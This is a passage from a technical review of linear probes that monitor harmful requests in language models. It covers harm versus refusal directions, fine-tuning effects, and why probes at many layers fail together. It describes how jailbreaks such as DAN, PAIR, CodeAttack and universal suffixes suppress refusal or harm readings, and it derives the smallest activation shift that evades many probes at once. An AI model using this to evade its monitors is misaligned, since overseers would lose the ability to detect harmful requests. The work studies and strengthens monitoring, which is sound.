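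The researchers chose an amplification that would push the refusal component above its usual level, so some increase in refusals was to be expected. But amplifying random features by the same amount made the model refuse only 18% of the harmful requests it had answered. The model's refusals therefore depend partly on grammar.

A model's representation of harm may depend on grammar much less than its refusal does. Klerings and colleagues trained a simple harm classifier on the activations of imperative requests and tested it on seven other grammatical forms. In several models, its accuracy stayed near 70% across these forms. This suggests that a change of form can weaken refusal without hiding harm, but 70% is modest when guessing gives 50%.

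*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that harmless variation can also be removed from a probe for AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. The probe's direction ran from the average change in activations during harmless steps to the average change during harmful ones. Ordinary tool use also moved activations along this direction, and these movements added up over a long task. The researchers removed the average harmless movement and its main directions of variation from the probe's direction. On one benchmark, this raised the AUROC for complete tasks from 0.57–0.71 to 0.90–0.98 across six models. When they examined the removed directions in one model, many distinguished tool outputs from user messages, or one tool from another, so the original direction had mixed harm with the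 format of the conversation.

### Evidence that probes read more than words

Several controlled tests support the reply that probes also detect something about harm. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied frozen probes to requests from a source they hadn't used in training. The probes had an AUROC of 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a frozen text-only classifier. The same study shows how easily a surface cue can enter an experiment. In an earlier version of one experiment, the item numbers in the prompts were correlated with the labels. In another, response length alone gave an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama. Length-matched tests on fine-tuned models avoid this problem.

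Llorente-Saguer obtained much better results on new data than Wang, Wei and colleagues. The study removed final punctuation and computed a direction from 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca instructions. Across 12 models, the direction had a mean AUROC of 0.982 on an evaluation that included HarmBench and the harmless half of XSTest. The results may be better partly because both training sets consist of instructions, so the probe couldn't separate them by treating questions as harmful.

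In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained text-only classifiers to separate AdvBench from the harmless half of XSTest, and they scored 0.976 to 0.987. A probe's high score on this kind of evaluation is therefore weak evidence that it reads more than words.

Schwarz therefore built a harder test with 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair have the same topic and similar phrasing, but one is harmful and the other is legitimate. For example, one might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it after an attack. Probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.86 on these pairs, compared with 0.54 to 0.57 for the text-only classifiers. The harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs.

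The probes detected some of the difference in what the user was asking for, but they also responded strongly to the topic. At thresholds set on the original data, they flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests. With new thresholds chosen on other pairs, their average error rate was still 23% to 33%. We would expect these results from weights that mix harm with something else.

Schwarz found better directions in the same models by using about 3,000 requests in 43 categories and a method that gives less weight to directions along which activations vary a lot for other reasons. Without any training on the pairs, these directions reached an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97 in three models. The method also formatted prompts and combined activations across tokens differently from the first one, so the more varied data may not be the only reason for the improvement.

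Probes trained directly on the pairs did even better, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. But text-only classifiers trained on the pairs reached about 0.95, so even carefully matched requests contained cues in their wording. Schwarz found no clear sign that activations added anything once a classifier could learn those cues.

### A test that could separate the two explanations

To test this view decisively, researchers would need pairs of harmful and harmless requests matched so closely that a text-only classifier trained on some pairs would do no better than chance on the rest. They could train one probe on these pairs and another on ordinary data, at the same layer and token, then test both on new harmful requests with the same universal evasion input added. If the input works by changing style, the probe trained on ordinary data should miss these requests, but the one trained on matched pairs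 should still flag them. If both probes miss them, surface cues in the ordinary training data can't be the whole explanation.

Researchers could also measure the style direction separately, using pairs of harmless requests that differ only in form, and calculate how much of the shift in activations lies along that direction. None of these studies tried either method with a universal evasion input. Their results make it likely that many published probes have a style component large enough to exploit, but they don't establish that universal inputs exploit it.

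## The view that harm stays represented when a probe misses it

On this view, universal evasion reveals a gap in what a probe measures, because the model still represents the harm at another token or in another direction. Most of the evidence comes from comparing two tokens near the end of the input.

### Two places to read a request

The chat template adds a few formatting tokens after the user's request to mark where a chat model's reply begins. The model computes the first word of its reply at the last of these tokens.

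In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) first observed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens that normally follow a request are left out. This suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. They then compared activations on harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. The informative exceptions were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

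At the request's last token, the activations for harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the template's last token, just before the reply, they were closer to those for accepted harmless requests. Refused harmless requests were closer to other harmless requests at the first position and to refused harmful requests at the second. Activations thus seem to group by harm at the end of the request and by the model's decision at the end of the template. Mishra and colleagues found a similar difference between the two positions in fifteen models.

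Zhao and colleagues also considered another possible explanation for the grouping at the template's last token. The model may have misclassified the harmfulness of the exceptional requests, in which case activations there would still group by the model's own classification of harm. They changed the activations directly to distinguish the two explanations.

### Steering along each direction

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction the same way as the refusal direction, but at the last token of the request instead of the last token of the template. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

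Adding the harmfulness direction made models refuse harmless requests, just as adding the refusal direction does, so refusal alone can't show what each direction represents. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, which made the correct answer for a harmful request a word of agreement. The table shows two of their examples.

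| The user wants to | Answer without steering | After steering along harmfulness | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The cake example is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because "No" is both the correct answer and a word that expresses refusal. The bomb example is more informative, because adding the direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If the direction made requests seem more harmful, it should have reinforced "Certainly". It apparently promotes words of refusal whatever the question. The model's judgement of harm may still have changed, since a strong push toward "No" could hide that change.

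A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal direction" is a functional name, and that the direction works shallowly, by eliciting words that mean refusal.

They also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. A universal evasion input could therefore lower the refusal reading for many kinds of request with one shift at the template's last token, but hiding the harm at the request's last token might require a shift along several directions.

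### How the separation changes with depth

*HARC*, from July 2026, measured the cosine similarity of the two directions at every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, it peaked around layer 12 and was lowest in the late layers, from about 20 to 28. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, with no peak in the middle, and rose sharply at layer 28. The separation at these two tokens also varied among the three other model families in the study, so no single range of layers is right for every model.

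The cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions determines how much a loss of refusal affects a harm probe. If two directions of length 1 have cosine similarity c, moving an activation a distance L against one lowers its component along the other by cL. A shift of 10 units against refusal therefore lowers the harm reading by 8 if c = 0.8, but by only 1 if c = 0.1. A harm probe in a middle layer of Llama could thus fail along with refusal, while one in a late layer still worked.

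Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, offer a partial explanation of the difference between layers. Each layer adds two updates to the residual stream, one from attention and one from an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. They measured how far an activation h favours words of refusal with

RES(h) = log Σ exp(z_r) − log Σ exp(z_c)

where z_r and z_c are the scores that h would give to refusal words and compliance words as the next token, and each sum runs over one set of words. The change in this quantity across an update measures how much refusal the update writes.

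Across 18 pairs of base and chat models, harm was easier to read from the attention updates than from the MLP updates, especially in early layers. In every chat model, the MLPs contributed more than attention to the extra refusal that harmful requests produced. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 64% of the MLPs' positive contribution in the chat models, compared with 23% in the base models. A request can therefore be recognisable as harmful long before the layers that produce most of the refusal.

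### Harm readings in 138 fine-tuned models

Developers often fine-tune chat models on ordinary data, which can weaken the models' refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked whether such models lose the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or keep it but refuse less often. They fitted probes on eight chat models, then applied the frozen probes to 138 fine-tuned versions.

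The original models had 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers trained 120 of the versions with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and 18 by updating all the weights. The training data were three sets of general instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca) and two sets of questions, on mathematics and medicine. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points, the researchers' threshold for weakened refusal.

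For each version, they divided the probe's separation d' by its value in the original model to get the share retained. The table gives the median share and two other measures.

| Measure | Request's last token | Template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Separation retained, refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Separation retained, refusal kept | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Lowest AUROC in any version | 0.9987 | 0.981 |
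| Harmful requests missed at the old threshold, refusal weakened | At most 3% | Median 39% |

At the request's last token, every version kept between 0.97 and 1.13 times the original separation along the probe's direction, including one based on Ministral 8B that answered 91.7% of the harmful requests. Activations at this token did move, typically by about half the original class gap in the versions with weakened refusal. The separation also survived when Tsatsos applied probes to related models.

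At the template's last token, scores on harmful requests moved toward the harmless side, while scores on harmless requests stayed where they were. In the versions with weakened refusal, the gap between the two groups' mean scores shrank to a median of 0.53 times its original size, and the spread of scores grew by a factor of 1.30. Dividing 0.53 by 1.30 gives about 0.41, close to the reported 0.38.

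This change barely lowers AUROC because the classes started so far apart. If d' was 8 in the original model and the fine-tuned version keeps 0.38 of it, or about 3, AUROC for bell-shaped scores falls only from 1.00 to 0.98. In that case, a new threshold would restore most of the detection.

The study tested Llama 3.1 8B on one request, for instructions on how to rob a bank. The original model refused. It produced a plan after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but still refused after the same amount of training on mathematics problems. The study placed the request on a scale where 0 is the original model's mean for harmless requests and 1 is its mean for harmful ones. At the template's last token, the request's position fell from 1.02 to 0.52 after the Alpaca training and stayed at 1.01 after the mathematics training. At the request's last token, the frozen probe still classified it as harmful.

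Cao and colleagues give readings at both tokens for three more requests, before and after the Alpaca training.

| Harmful request | Request's last token | Template's last token | Reply after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for scraping email addresses | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.65 → 0.01 | Complied |
| Stealing personal information for fraud | 1.23 → 1.37 | 0.97 → 0.99 | Refused |
| Growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.30 | Declined with a warning |

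After training, the email request is indistinguishable from an average harmless request at the template's last token, but close to an average harmful one a few tokens earlier. A developer who read only the last token could wrongly conclude that the model had stopped representing the harm. The bacteria request shows that a low reading at the last token doesn't guarantee compliance either.

The pattern holds beyond these examples. At the template's last token, the requests that fine-tuned models answered had a median position of 0.39, compared with 0.62 for those they still refused. At the request's last token, the answered ones remained at 0.95. The original model's scores poorly predicted which requests a fine-tuned version would answer, so the answered requests were mostly not borderline cases already.

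### What the controls rule out

Training on replies might disturb everything represented at the template's last token, since the model computes the first word of its reply there. To check this, Cao and colleagues froze a probe for an unrelated property, whether a request was longer than average. At that token, the length probe retained a median of 0.58 of its separation in versions where refusal weakened and 0.72 in versions where it held. Some of the disturbance is therefore general, but the harm probe followed refusal much more closely. In all eight models, the harm probe retained less separation in every version with weakened refusal than in any version where refusal held. The length probe showed this pattern in only two models.

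Fitting a new linear probe to each version raised the retained separation at the template's last token from 0.38 to 0.67. So part of the apparent loss occurred because the information moved to a direction that the frozen probe didn't measure. A probe that misses harm may therefore be measuring the wrong direction as well as the wrong token.

The AUROC of 0.9987 at the request's last token may overstate how well the probes detect harm, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and the probes could have relied partly on surface cues. Matching requests by length changed little. On requests from other sources, the probes were weaker even in the original models, separating harmful from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96. On those requests, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 84% of the separation at the request's last token and 46% at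 the template's last token. The difference between the positions remains, but the harm signal at the request is not fully preserved.

The thresholds also transferred badly to these sources. In the original models, the probe at the request's last token flagged only 27% to 51% of the new harmful requests. The probe at the template's last token flagged 97% to 99% of them, but it also flagged 47% to 83% of the OR-Bench prompts, which are harmless but written to sound harmful, and which models tend to refuse. Moving a monitor to the request's last token would therefore require a new threshold and probably more varied training data.

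### Inputs that leave the weights unchanged

Harm readings at the request's last token that survive ordinary fine-tuning might not survive a deliberate search for an evasion input. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, whereas an evasion input leaves them fixed and changes the activations they produce. The Alpaca training did not reward the model for lowering the harm reading at that token, but someone searching for an input to evade a probe there would be selecting for inputs that lower it.

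The position of the addition also matters. A suffix can't change activations within the original request, so a probe at the end of that request would give the same score with or without it. But a monitor normally receives the request and suffix as one message, whose last token belongs to the suffix. A fair test would need readings at the ends of the original request, the suffix and the template. An addition before the request can change all of these readings.

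Measurements on jailbreaks are the nearest available evidence, since jailbreaks also leave the weights fixed. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally suppressed the refusal reading, while the harmfulness reading stayed high for some of them. *HARC* compared three kinds of successful jailbreak in a late layer of Llama:

- DAN prompts, which ask the model to adopt an unrestricted persona, kept the harm reading high and suppressed refusal.
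- PAIR prompts suppressed the harm reading, as described earlier, but the refusal direction remained active.
- CodeAttack prompts suppressed both readings and lay close to harmless prompts.

DAN and CodeAttack each apply a reusable format to many requests, so they resemble a universal input more than PAIR does. One preserved the harm reading and the other removed it, so a format that works on many requests can succeed whether or not it removes that reading.

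Different measurements can also give different results for the same attack. Weng and colleagues found that PAIR prompts kept a stronger harm signal than another rewriting attack and had weak refusal writing, nearly the opposite of what *HARC* found. *HARC* measured harm with a difference of means at the request's last token, while Weng and colleagues combined probes on attention updates. A claim that an attack "hides harm" should therefore specify the token and the measurement.

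*HARC* also measured harm over the first 32 tokens of the reply. DAN and PAIR produced readings similar to those of ordinary harmful replies, and CodeAttack produced moderate ones. This suggests that a monitor could catch some requests after the reply has begun. It is weaker evidence that the model represented the harm all along, because those tokens contain the harmful text the model has just written.

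Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, describe the same uncertainty for requests disguised by an encoding. An encoding could leave the harm representation intact and disrupt only its later use, or it could damage the representation itself, and we can't tell which from refusal rates. They tried to find out with a transferred probe but withdrew the result. The 138-model study remains an analogy for universal evasion inputs until someone takes the same readings with the weights held fixed.

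### Training the two directions to act together

If some attacks suppress refusal while harm stays readable, a developer could train the model to activate both together. *HARC* does this with an extra training loss. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the request's last token, and p_ref the similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the template's last token. For a harmful request the loss is

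max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

which is zero only when both similarities reach the margin m. For harmless requests, the loss penalises any positive similarity. The method applies the same idea to the reply tokens, trains explicit refusals and keeps replies to harmless requests close to the original model's.

The table compares *HARC* with ordinary refusal training on the same data. The attack columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the last column gives the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

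| Model and training | PAIR | CodeAttack | Mean of four attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 47.0 | 35.0 | 43.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal training | 4.7 | 45.5 | 15.7 | 23.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, *HARC* | 6.0 | 29.0 | 9.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 74.8 | 41.7 | 63.2 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, refusal training | 15.7 | 50.5 | 25.7 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, *HARC* | 14.0 | 34.0 | 13.3 | 2.6 |

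The method gave better protection on average and refused fewer harmless prompts, but it helped little against CodeAttack. CodeAttack prompts produce activations nearly perpendicular to both directions, so the training has almost no harm signal to strengthen. A universal input that removed the harm reading would probably cause the same problem. The study didn't test attacks designed with knowledge of the method, and fine-tuning on roughly 160 harmful examples undid it.

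Coupling might also weaken harm probes. After training, the harm and refusal directions were more similar in the targeted late layers, where they had differed most in Llama. By the earlier calculation, an input that pushes against refusal would then lower the harm probe's reading more than before. The trained model may refuse more reliably while its harm probe becomes less independent of refusal, though *HARC* didn't test this.

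### Whether the model uses the information

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To answer the bank-robbery request with a relevant plan, a model has to represent that the request is about robbing a bank, and a probe could infer harm from that topic alone. On this argument, some harm information will stay readable as long as the model represents what the request is about, even if that information has no effect on whether the model refuses.

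Evidence from base models supports this concern. Weng and colleagues could already read harm from the base models' activations. Post-training didn't systematically make this easier, but refusal writing by the MLPs increased in all 18 pairs. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that three base models separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for their chat versions. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.834 to 0.846. Much of the separation therefore exists before safety training, and some of it can be achieved from vocabulary alone.

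The same study fine-tuned six chat models on 100 harmful examples each, which nearly eliminated refusal. Frozen probes still had an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995, although their accuracy at the old threshold was at most 60% in 49 of 72 measurements. When the researchers replaced a fine-tuned model's activations at a suitable layer with those of the original model, it refused again. The later layers could therefore still produce a refusal, but they didn't do so from the fine-tuned model's own activations, even though a probe could usually still rank those by harm. Refusal evidently depended on more than the ranking that the probe measured.

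Evidence also suggests that harm information influences intact chat models. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed their answers about harm. Weng and colleagues changed attention updates in earlier layers, which shifted the refusal reading. Restoring the original MLP updates in later layers then removed much of the shift. These interventions suggest that a path exists from recognising harm to refusing it, but they don't show that the path still works when an evasion input is present.

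A monitor can use the information even if the model doesn't. Zhao and colleagues built one, called Latent Guard, from the grouping at the request's last token. On persuasive jailbreaks of Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. But an attacker who knew about Latent Guard could search for inputs that lower its harm reading, so its accuracy on ordinary jailbreaks is a poor guide to its accuracy against such an attacker.

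## Why probes at different layers can fail together

Adding probes at more layers helps catch evasion only if the probes miss different requests. If ten probes each missed 20% of harmful requests independently, all ten would miss the same request about once in ten million, but if they all missed the same requests, the combined miss rate would still be 20%. Existing measurements suggest that failures are far from independent. For example, successful suffixes lowered activations' similarity with the refusal direction across layers, and PAIR prompts pushed the harm reading below zero at nearly every layer.

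An input can evade probes at several layers for at least three reasons, each of which could hold even if the layers represent harm differently. Joint failure is therefore not enough to show that all the layers represent harm with the same feature and that the input suppresses it.

### Three explanations

The residual stream may carry a single shift from one layer to later ones. If an addition to the input changes what layer 5 writes, the change also affects a probe at layer 20 unless the layers in between cancel it or rotate it until it is orthogonal to the probe's weights. On this account, the probes fail together because they all measure the same shift.

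The probes' failures may also share an upstream cause. Attention brings information about the request to the final tokens at many layers. If the addition draws attention away from the request, each of these layers brings in less of that information, so all the probes that read the final tokens receive less of it. Undoing the shift at one layer would help only briefly, because the next layers would again bring in too little.

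Finally, probes at different layers may have learned the same shortcut, because developers usually train them on the same labelled requests. If a style cue separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, every probe can learn that cue from its own layer's activations. An addition that removes the cue then lowers all the scores.

The shortcut explanation is about the probes' weights, while the other two are about the activations, so they can be true together. For example, an addition could redirect attention and so remove the style cue that all the probes rely on.

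### What it costs to evade many probes at once

We can compare probes at different layers by tracing their weight vectors back to the same early layer. If we add a small vector δ to that layer's activation, the shift reaches a later layer multiplied by the Jacobians of all the layers in between, as *Later Is Better* (2026) sets out for image transformers. (A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that shows how small changes to its input change its output.) If P_ℓ is the product of these matrices up to layer ℓ, and w_ℓ is the weight vector of the probe there, the probe's score changes by (P_ℓᵀ w_ℓ)·δ. As in the earlier calculation for a single probe, P_ℓᵀ w_ℓ is the weight vector traced back. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes a tool that traces the directions of output words back in the same way, using a Jacobian averaged over many texts. Scaled to length 1, the traced-back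 vector is a normal n_ℓ in the early layer's space. If the request's score is s_ℓ above the threshold, its margin in that space is s_ℓ divided by the length of P_ℓᵀ w_ℓ.

Now suppose there are L probes with equal margins a, and every pair of normals has cosine ρ. To evade them all, δ must satisfy n_ℓ·δ ≤ −a for each probe. Adding up these L conditions gives

(n_1 + n_2 + … + n_L)·δ ≤ −La

The squared length of the sum in brackets contains L terms equal to 1 and L(L − 1) terms equal to ρ, so its length is √(L(1 + (L − 1)ρ)). A dot product can't be larger in size than the product of the two lengths, so δ must be at least this long:

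La / √(L(1 + (L − 1)ρ)) = a·√(L / (1 + (L − 1)ρ))

A shift directly opposite the sum of the normals has exactly this length and evades every probe. The table gives the length as a multiple of a.

| Cosine between normals (ρ) | 10 probes | 30 probes | 100 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

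A shift that evades 30 probes with orthogonal normals is only about 5.5 times as long as one that evades a single probe. A random shift would have to be far longer to cross even one boundary. Joint evasion is therefore possible even when the probes are unrelated, and only the length of the shift indicates how aligned they are. If the shortest shift that evades 30 probes were three times as long as the shortest for one, the average cosine would be about 0.08. The table also shows that slight alignment removes most of the benefit of adding layers. For any positive ρ, the length levels off at a/√ρ as more probes are added.

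Another reason to expect a joint shift is that the probes are trained on the same labels. Let D be the vector from the harmless mean to the harmful mean at the early layer, and suppose that each probe's boundary lies halfway between the two means at its own layer. Then n_ℓ·D = 2a for every probe, where a is the margin of the harmful mean. A shift of −D/2 moves the average harmful request to every probe's boundary, so the shortest joint shift is at most half the class gap ‖D‖, even if the normals are orthogonal. A joint shift that is small compared with the class gap is therefore not evidence of a shared feature, and it is more useful to compare it with the shortest shift that evades a single probe.

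### Where the approximation breaks

As with a single probe, the matrices vary between requests. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a linear map can reproduce a language model's output for a given input almost exactly, but the map is valid only for that input.

Some directions may still behave consistently across requests. Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that an averaged Jacobian picks out directions along which small changes grow from layer to layer and have similar effects across tokens and contexts. A universal shift that reached many layers would need much the same properties. But they checked the theory on small artificial prediction tasks, so it isn't known whether models represent harm along such directions.

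The Jacobian of an attention layer has to include how the attention weights change with the input. *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks* (2026) traces vectors back through attention with a simpler rule that is exact only when those weights stay fixed. An addition that works by redirecting attention changes the weights a lot, so the rule is least reliable when the cause lies in upstream attention.

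The approximation also holds only for small shifts. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made small random changes to a prompt's embeddings and tracked the model's hidden states as it generated text. The states often stayed close to those from the unchanged prompt at first, then suddenly diverged. The approximation could fail abruptly at such a point.

In real models, probes also have unequal margins. In the image transformers that *Later Is Better* tested, a disturbance had more effect the earlier it entered, because it passed through more layers that could amplify it. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) found a similar pattern in BERT, an older 12-layer language model, where replacing one word changed the activations more at each successive layer except the last. If the layers amplify a shift along a deep probe's weights,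 a smaller shift at an early layer is enough to cross that probe's margin. A few probes with large margins could then account for most of the size of the shift needed to evade all the probes together.

### Why rotation does not make failures independent

Directions that represent the same concept at different layers often differ greatly. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) computed difference-in-means directions for 17 concepts, including deception, urgency and sarcasm, in 29 base models. Henry divided each model's depth into zones around the layers where a concept's two classes separate best, then compared the directions at the first and last layers of a zone. Across 493 pairs of concept and model, the mean cosine was 0.285, and in 15% of pairs it was below 0.1.

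Sampling error explains little of this difference. When Henry estimated a direction twice at the same layer, from separate halves of the examples, the two estimates had a mean cosine of 0.970. Henry ran this check at the layer with the best separation, so the figure is probably lower at the first layer of a zone, which is noisier. The 0.285 depends on how the method divides a model into zones, because longer zones show more rotation. It doesn't measure rotation from the first layer of the model to the last, because many concepts have several zones in one model.

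*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compared probes for a model's preferences across nearly 60 layers. The probes' weights fell into two groups. Those at layers 29 to 59 had cosine similarities of at least 0.5 with one another, while those at layers 2 to 17 were nearly orthogonal to them. A probe trained at one late layer also predicted well at other late layers, but probes transferred poorly between early and late layers.

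A shift that fools an early probe can also fool a late one, even when the two probes' weight vectors are orthogonal. These results seem to suggest otherwise, but they compare vectors from different layers without accounting for how the layers in between transform the activations. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the layer between two probes rotates every activation by 90 degrees, so that (5, 0) becomes (0, 5). The probe before the layer has weights (1, 0) and the probe after it has weights (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. But traced back through the rotation, the second probe's weights are also (1, 0). If the activation is shifted by (−4, 0) before the layer, it becomes (1, 0), which the layer rotates to (0, 1), and both probes' scores fall from 5 to 1.

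Probes with identical weights can also fail independently. Suppose both probes have weights (1, 0), and the layer between them replaces the first coordinate with a copy of the second. An activation of (5, 5) scores 5 at both layers. Shifting it by (−4, 0) gives (1, 5), which scores 1 before the layer and 5 after it. The cosine between directions at different layers therefore can't replace ρ in the formula, and it is a coincidence that 0.285 is close to one of the values in the table.

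Measurements of real layers make the rotating case plausible. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed exact Jacobians for every layer of three language models on 1,000 passages of ordinary text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the early layers acted almost like pure rotations. The paper compared the directions that a layer responds to most with the directions of its largest output. The overlap was about 0.04 at layer 2, close to the 0.016 expected of a pure rotation, and it rose to about 0.70 at layer 29. Early layers rotate activations in general, so a harm direction that rotates with them needn't represent anything new.

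They also multiplied the Jacobians together to see how many directions survive through all the layers. They measured this with effective rank, which counts the directions a matrix passes on and gives more weight to the stronger ones. Out of 4,096 directions, Llama's effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. In Gemma 4 E4B it fell to 5.9. In OLMo 3 7B it was about 326 before training and 42 after, so the models learn this bottleneck.

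A small shift at the first layer therefore affects the last layer mainly through a few directions. If we trace late probes back to the first layer, their normals should lie mostly within those directions, and at most seven vectors can be mutually orthogonal in seven dimensions. The normals should also point roughly the same way, because all the probes score harmful requests higher. Both expectations make a ρ above zero more likely. They also fit the earlier finding that ablating several mean-difference directions from different layers worked no better than ablating one. But the bottleneck is weaker over shorter distances, and Fernando and Guitchounts didn't test probes or harmful requests.

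### How far a shift is carried

A disturbance can defeat probes at many layers if the residual stream carries it far enough, which depends partly on how far apart the layers are. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, fitted linear maps that predict a token's activation at one layer from its activation several layers earlier, and tested how well the maps predicted individual features. If a map predicts a feature accurately, the stream has probably carried it forward; otherwise, later layers have probably computed it afresh.

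Many features at layer 10 could be predicted almost perfectly from one or four layers earlier. Accuracy fell over longer distances, and the estimated number of directions carried linearly fell from about 2,200 over one layer to about 1,300 over ten. This alone should often make probes at neighbouring layers fail together, but joint failures at distant layers need a further explanation. These results come from one model, and the maps between layers followed each token separately, so they missed anything that attention moved between tokens.

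Some disturbances to a model's activations seem to fade in later layers. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), researchers added a vector to the activations of one sentence at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. Over later layers, the disturbance's component along that vector shrank exponentially, and the activations became more similar to the undisturbed ones. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also found that later layers partly repaired disturbances confined to a few directions closely tied to the next word.

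The evidence that disturbances fade across layers is weaker than it appears. A disturbance can shrink along its original direction because the layers have rotated it. Disturbed and undisturbed activations can also look more similar because later layers have added a large shared component to both.

The same Llama experiment shows how a disturbance can have lasting effects even if it fades where it began. The researchers checked which of the prompt's five sentences gained the most attention from the final token. At layer 3, it was the disturbed sentence for all 32 attention heads in every trial. This was still true in 67% to 97% of cases in layers 4 to 8, and in an average of 37% in the last twelve layers, compared with 20% by chance. Information about the disturbance could therefore reach the final token through attention, and a probe there could fail after the original shift had gone.

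### Causes upstream of the probes

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* that universal jailbreak suffixes act mainly through the last tokens of the chat template. Probes that read those tokens at different layers therefore share a likely cause of failure, even if their weights have nothing in common. Probes that read the request's own tokens wouldn't share it. However, the finding is about whether the model complies, so it doesn't show that the same suffixes would evade harm probes.

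A few attention heads can change a representation at many later layers. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, computed the direction from false to true statements in Llama 3.1 8B, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. The two directions were nearly parallel at early layers, moved apart in the middle layers, and were almost opposite by the later layers. A truth probe fitted under the honest instruction would give reversed readings at every late layer once the model was told to lie, though the researchers didn't test this.

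Yang and colleagues then copied the activity of selected heads from runs with the lying instruction into honest runs. Copying a handful of heads in the middle layers reproduced most of the change in the model's answers and also increased the rotation. Copying the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the rotation and the behaviour probably have a common cause, but don't claim that one produces the other. Probes at a dozen late layers could therefore fail together because of changes in a few heads.

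In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced the scores of probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness back to the earlier features that produced them. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the features that contributed only to the toxicity score lowered that score from about 103 to 41 and never changed the model's next word. The contributing features varied between prompts and layers, but a common core appeared early and persisted through the network.

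This is the best evidence here that probes at different layers depend on the same features. If an evasion input suppressed those features, the probes' scores should fall together, but Palit and colleagues didn't test such an input. The features shared by toxicity probes could also represent offensive vocabulary as well as harm.

### Errors learned from the same data

Probes can make the same mistakes without sharing any activations. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared the errors of probes on different models, which have separate residual streams. For logistic-regression probes, errors were positively correlated in all 498 combinations of dataset and model pair. The correlation averaged 0.48, on a scale where 1 is the highest value the probes' error rates allow. For difference-of-means probes, errors were positively correlated in 89% of the combinations,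 and the average was 0.36.

A shortcut learned from the same data can explain these correlations, but so can mislabelled examples or examples that are hard for any probe. A shift carried forward within one model can't explain them. The errors occurred on ordinary test data, so evasion inputs might produce a different pattern.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how much of the correlation between probes' failures comes from the difficulty of the requests. They tested two probes at different depths of one model, both trained on the same data. Across 100 harmful requests, the probes' failures had a correlation of 0.646. But failures in two runs with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.620, because the model answers some harmful requests much more readily than others. After they accounted for this difference in difficulty, the correlation between the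 probes' failures was 0.268.

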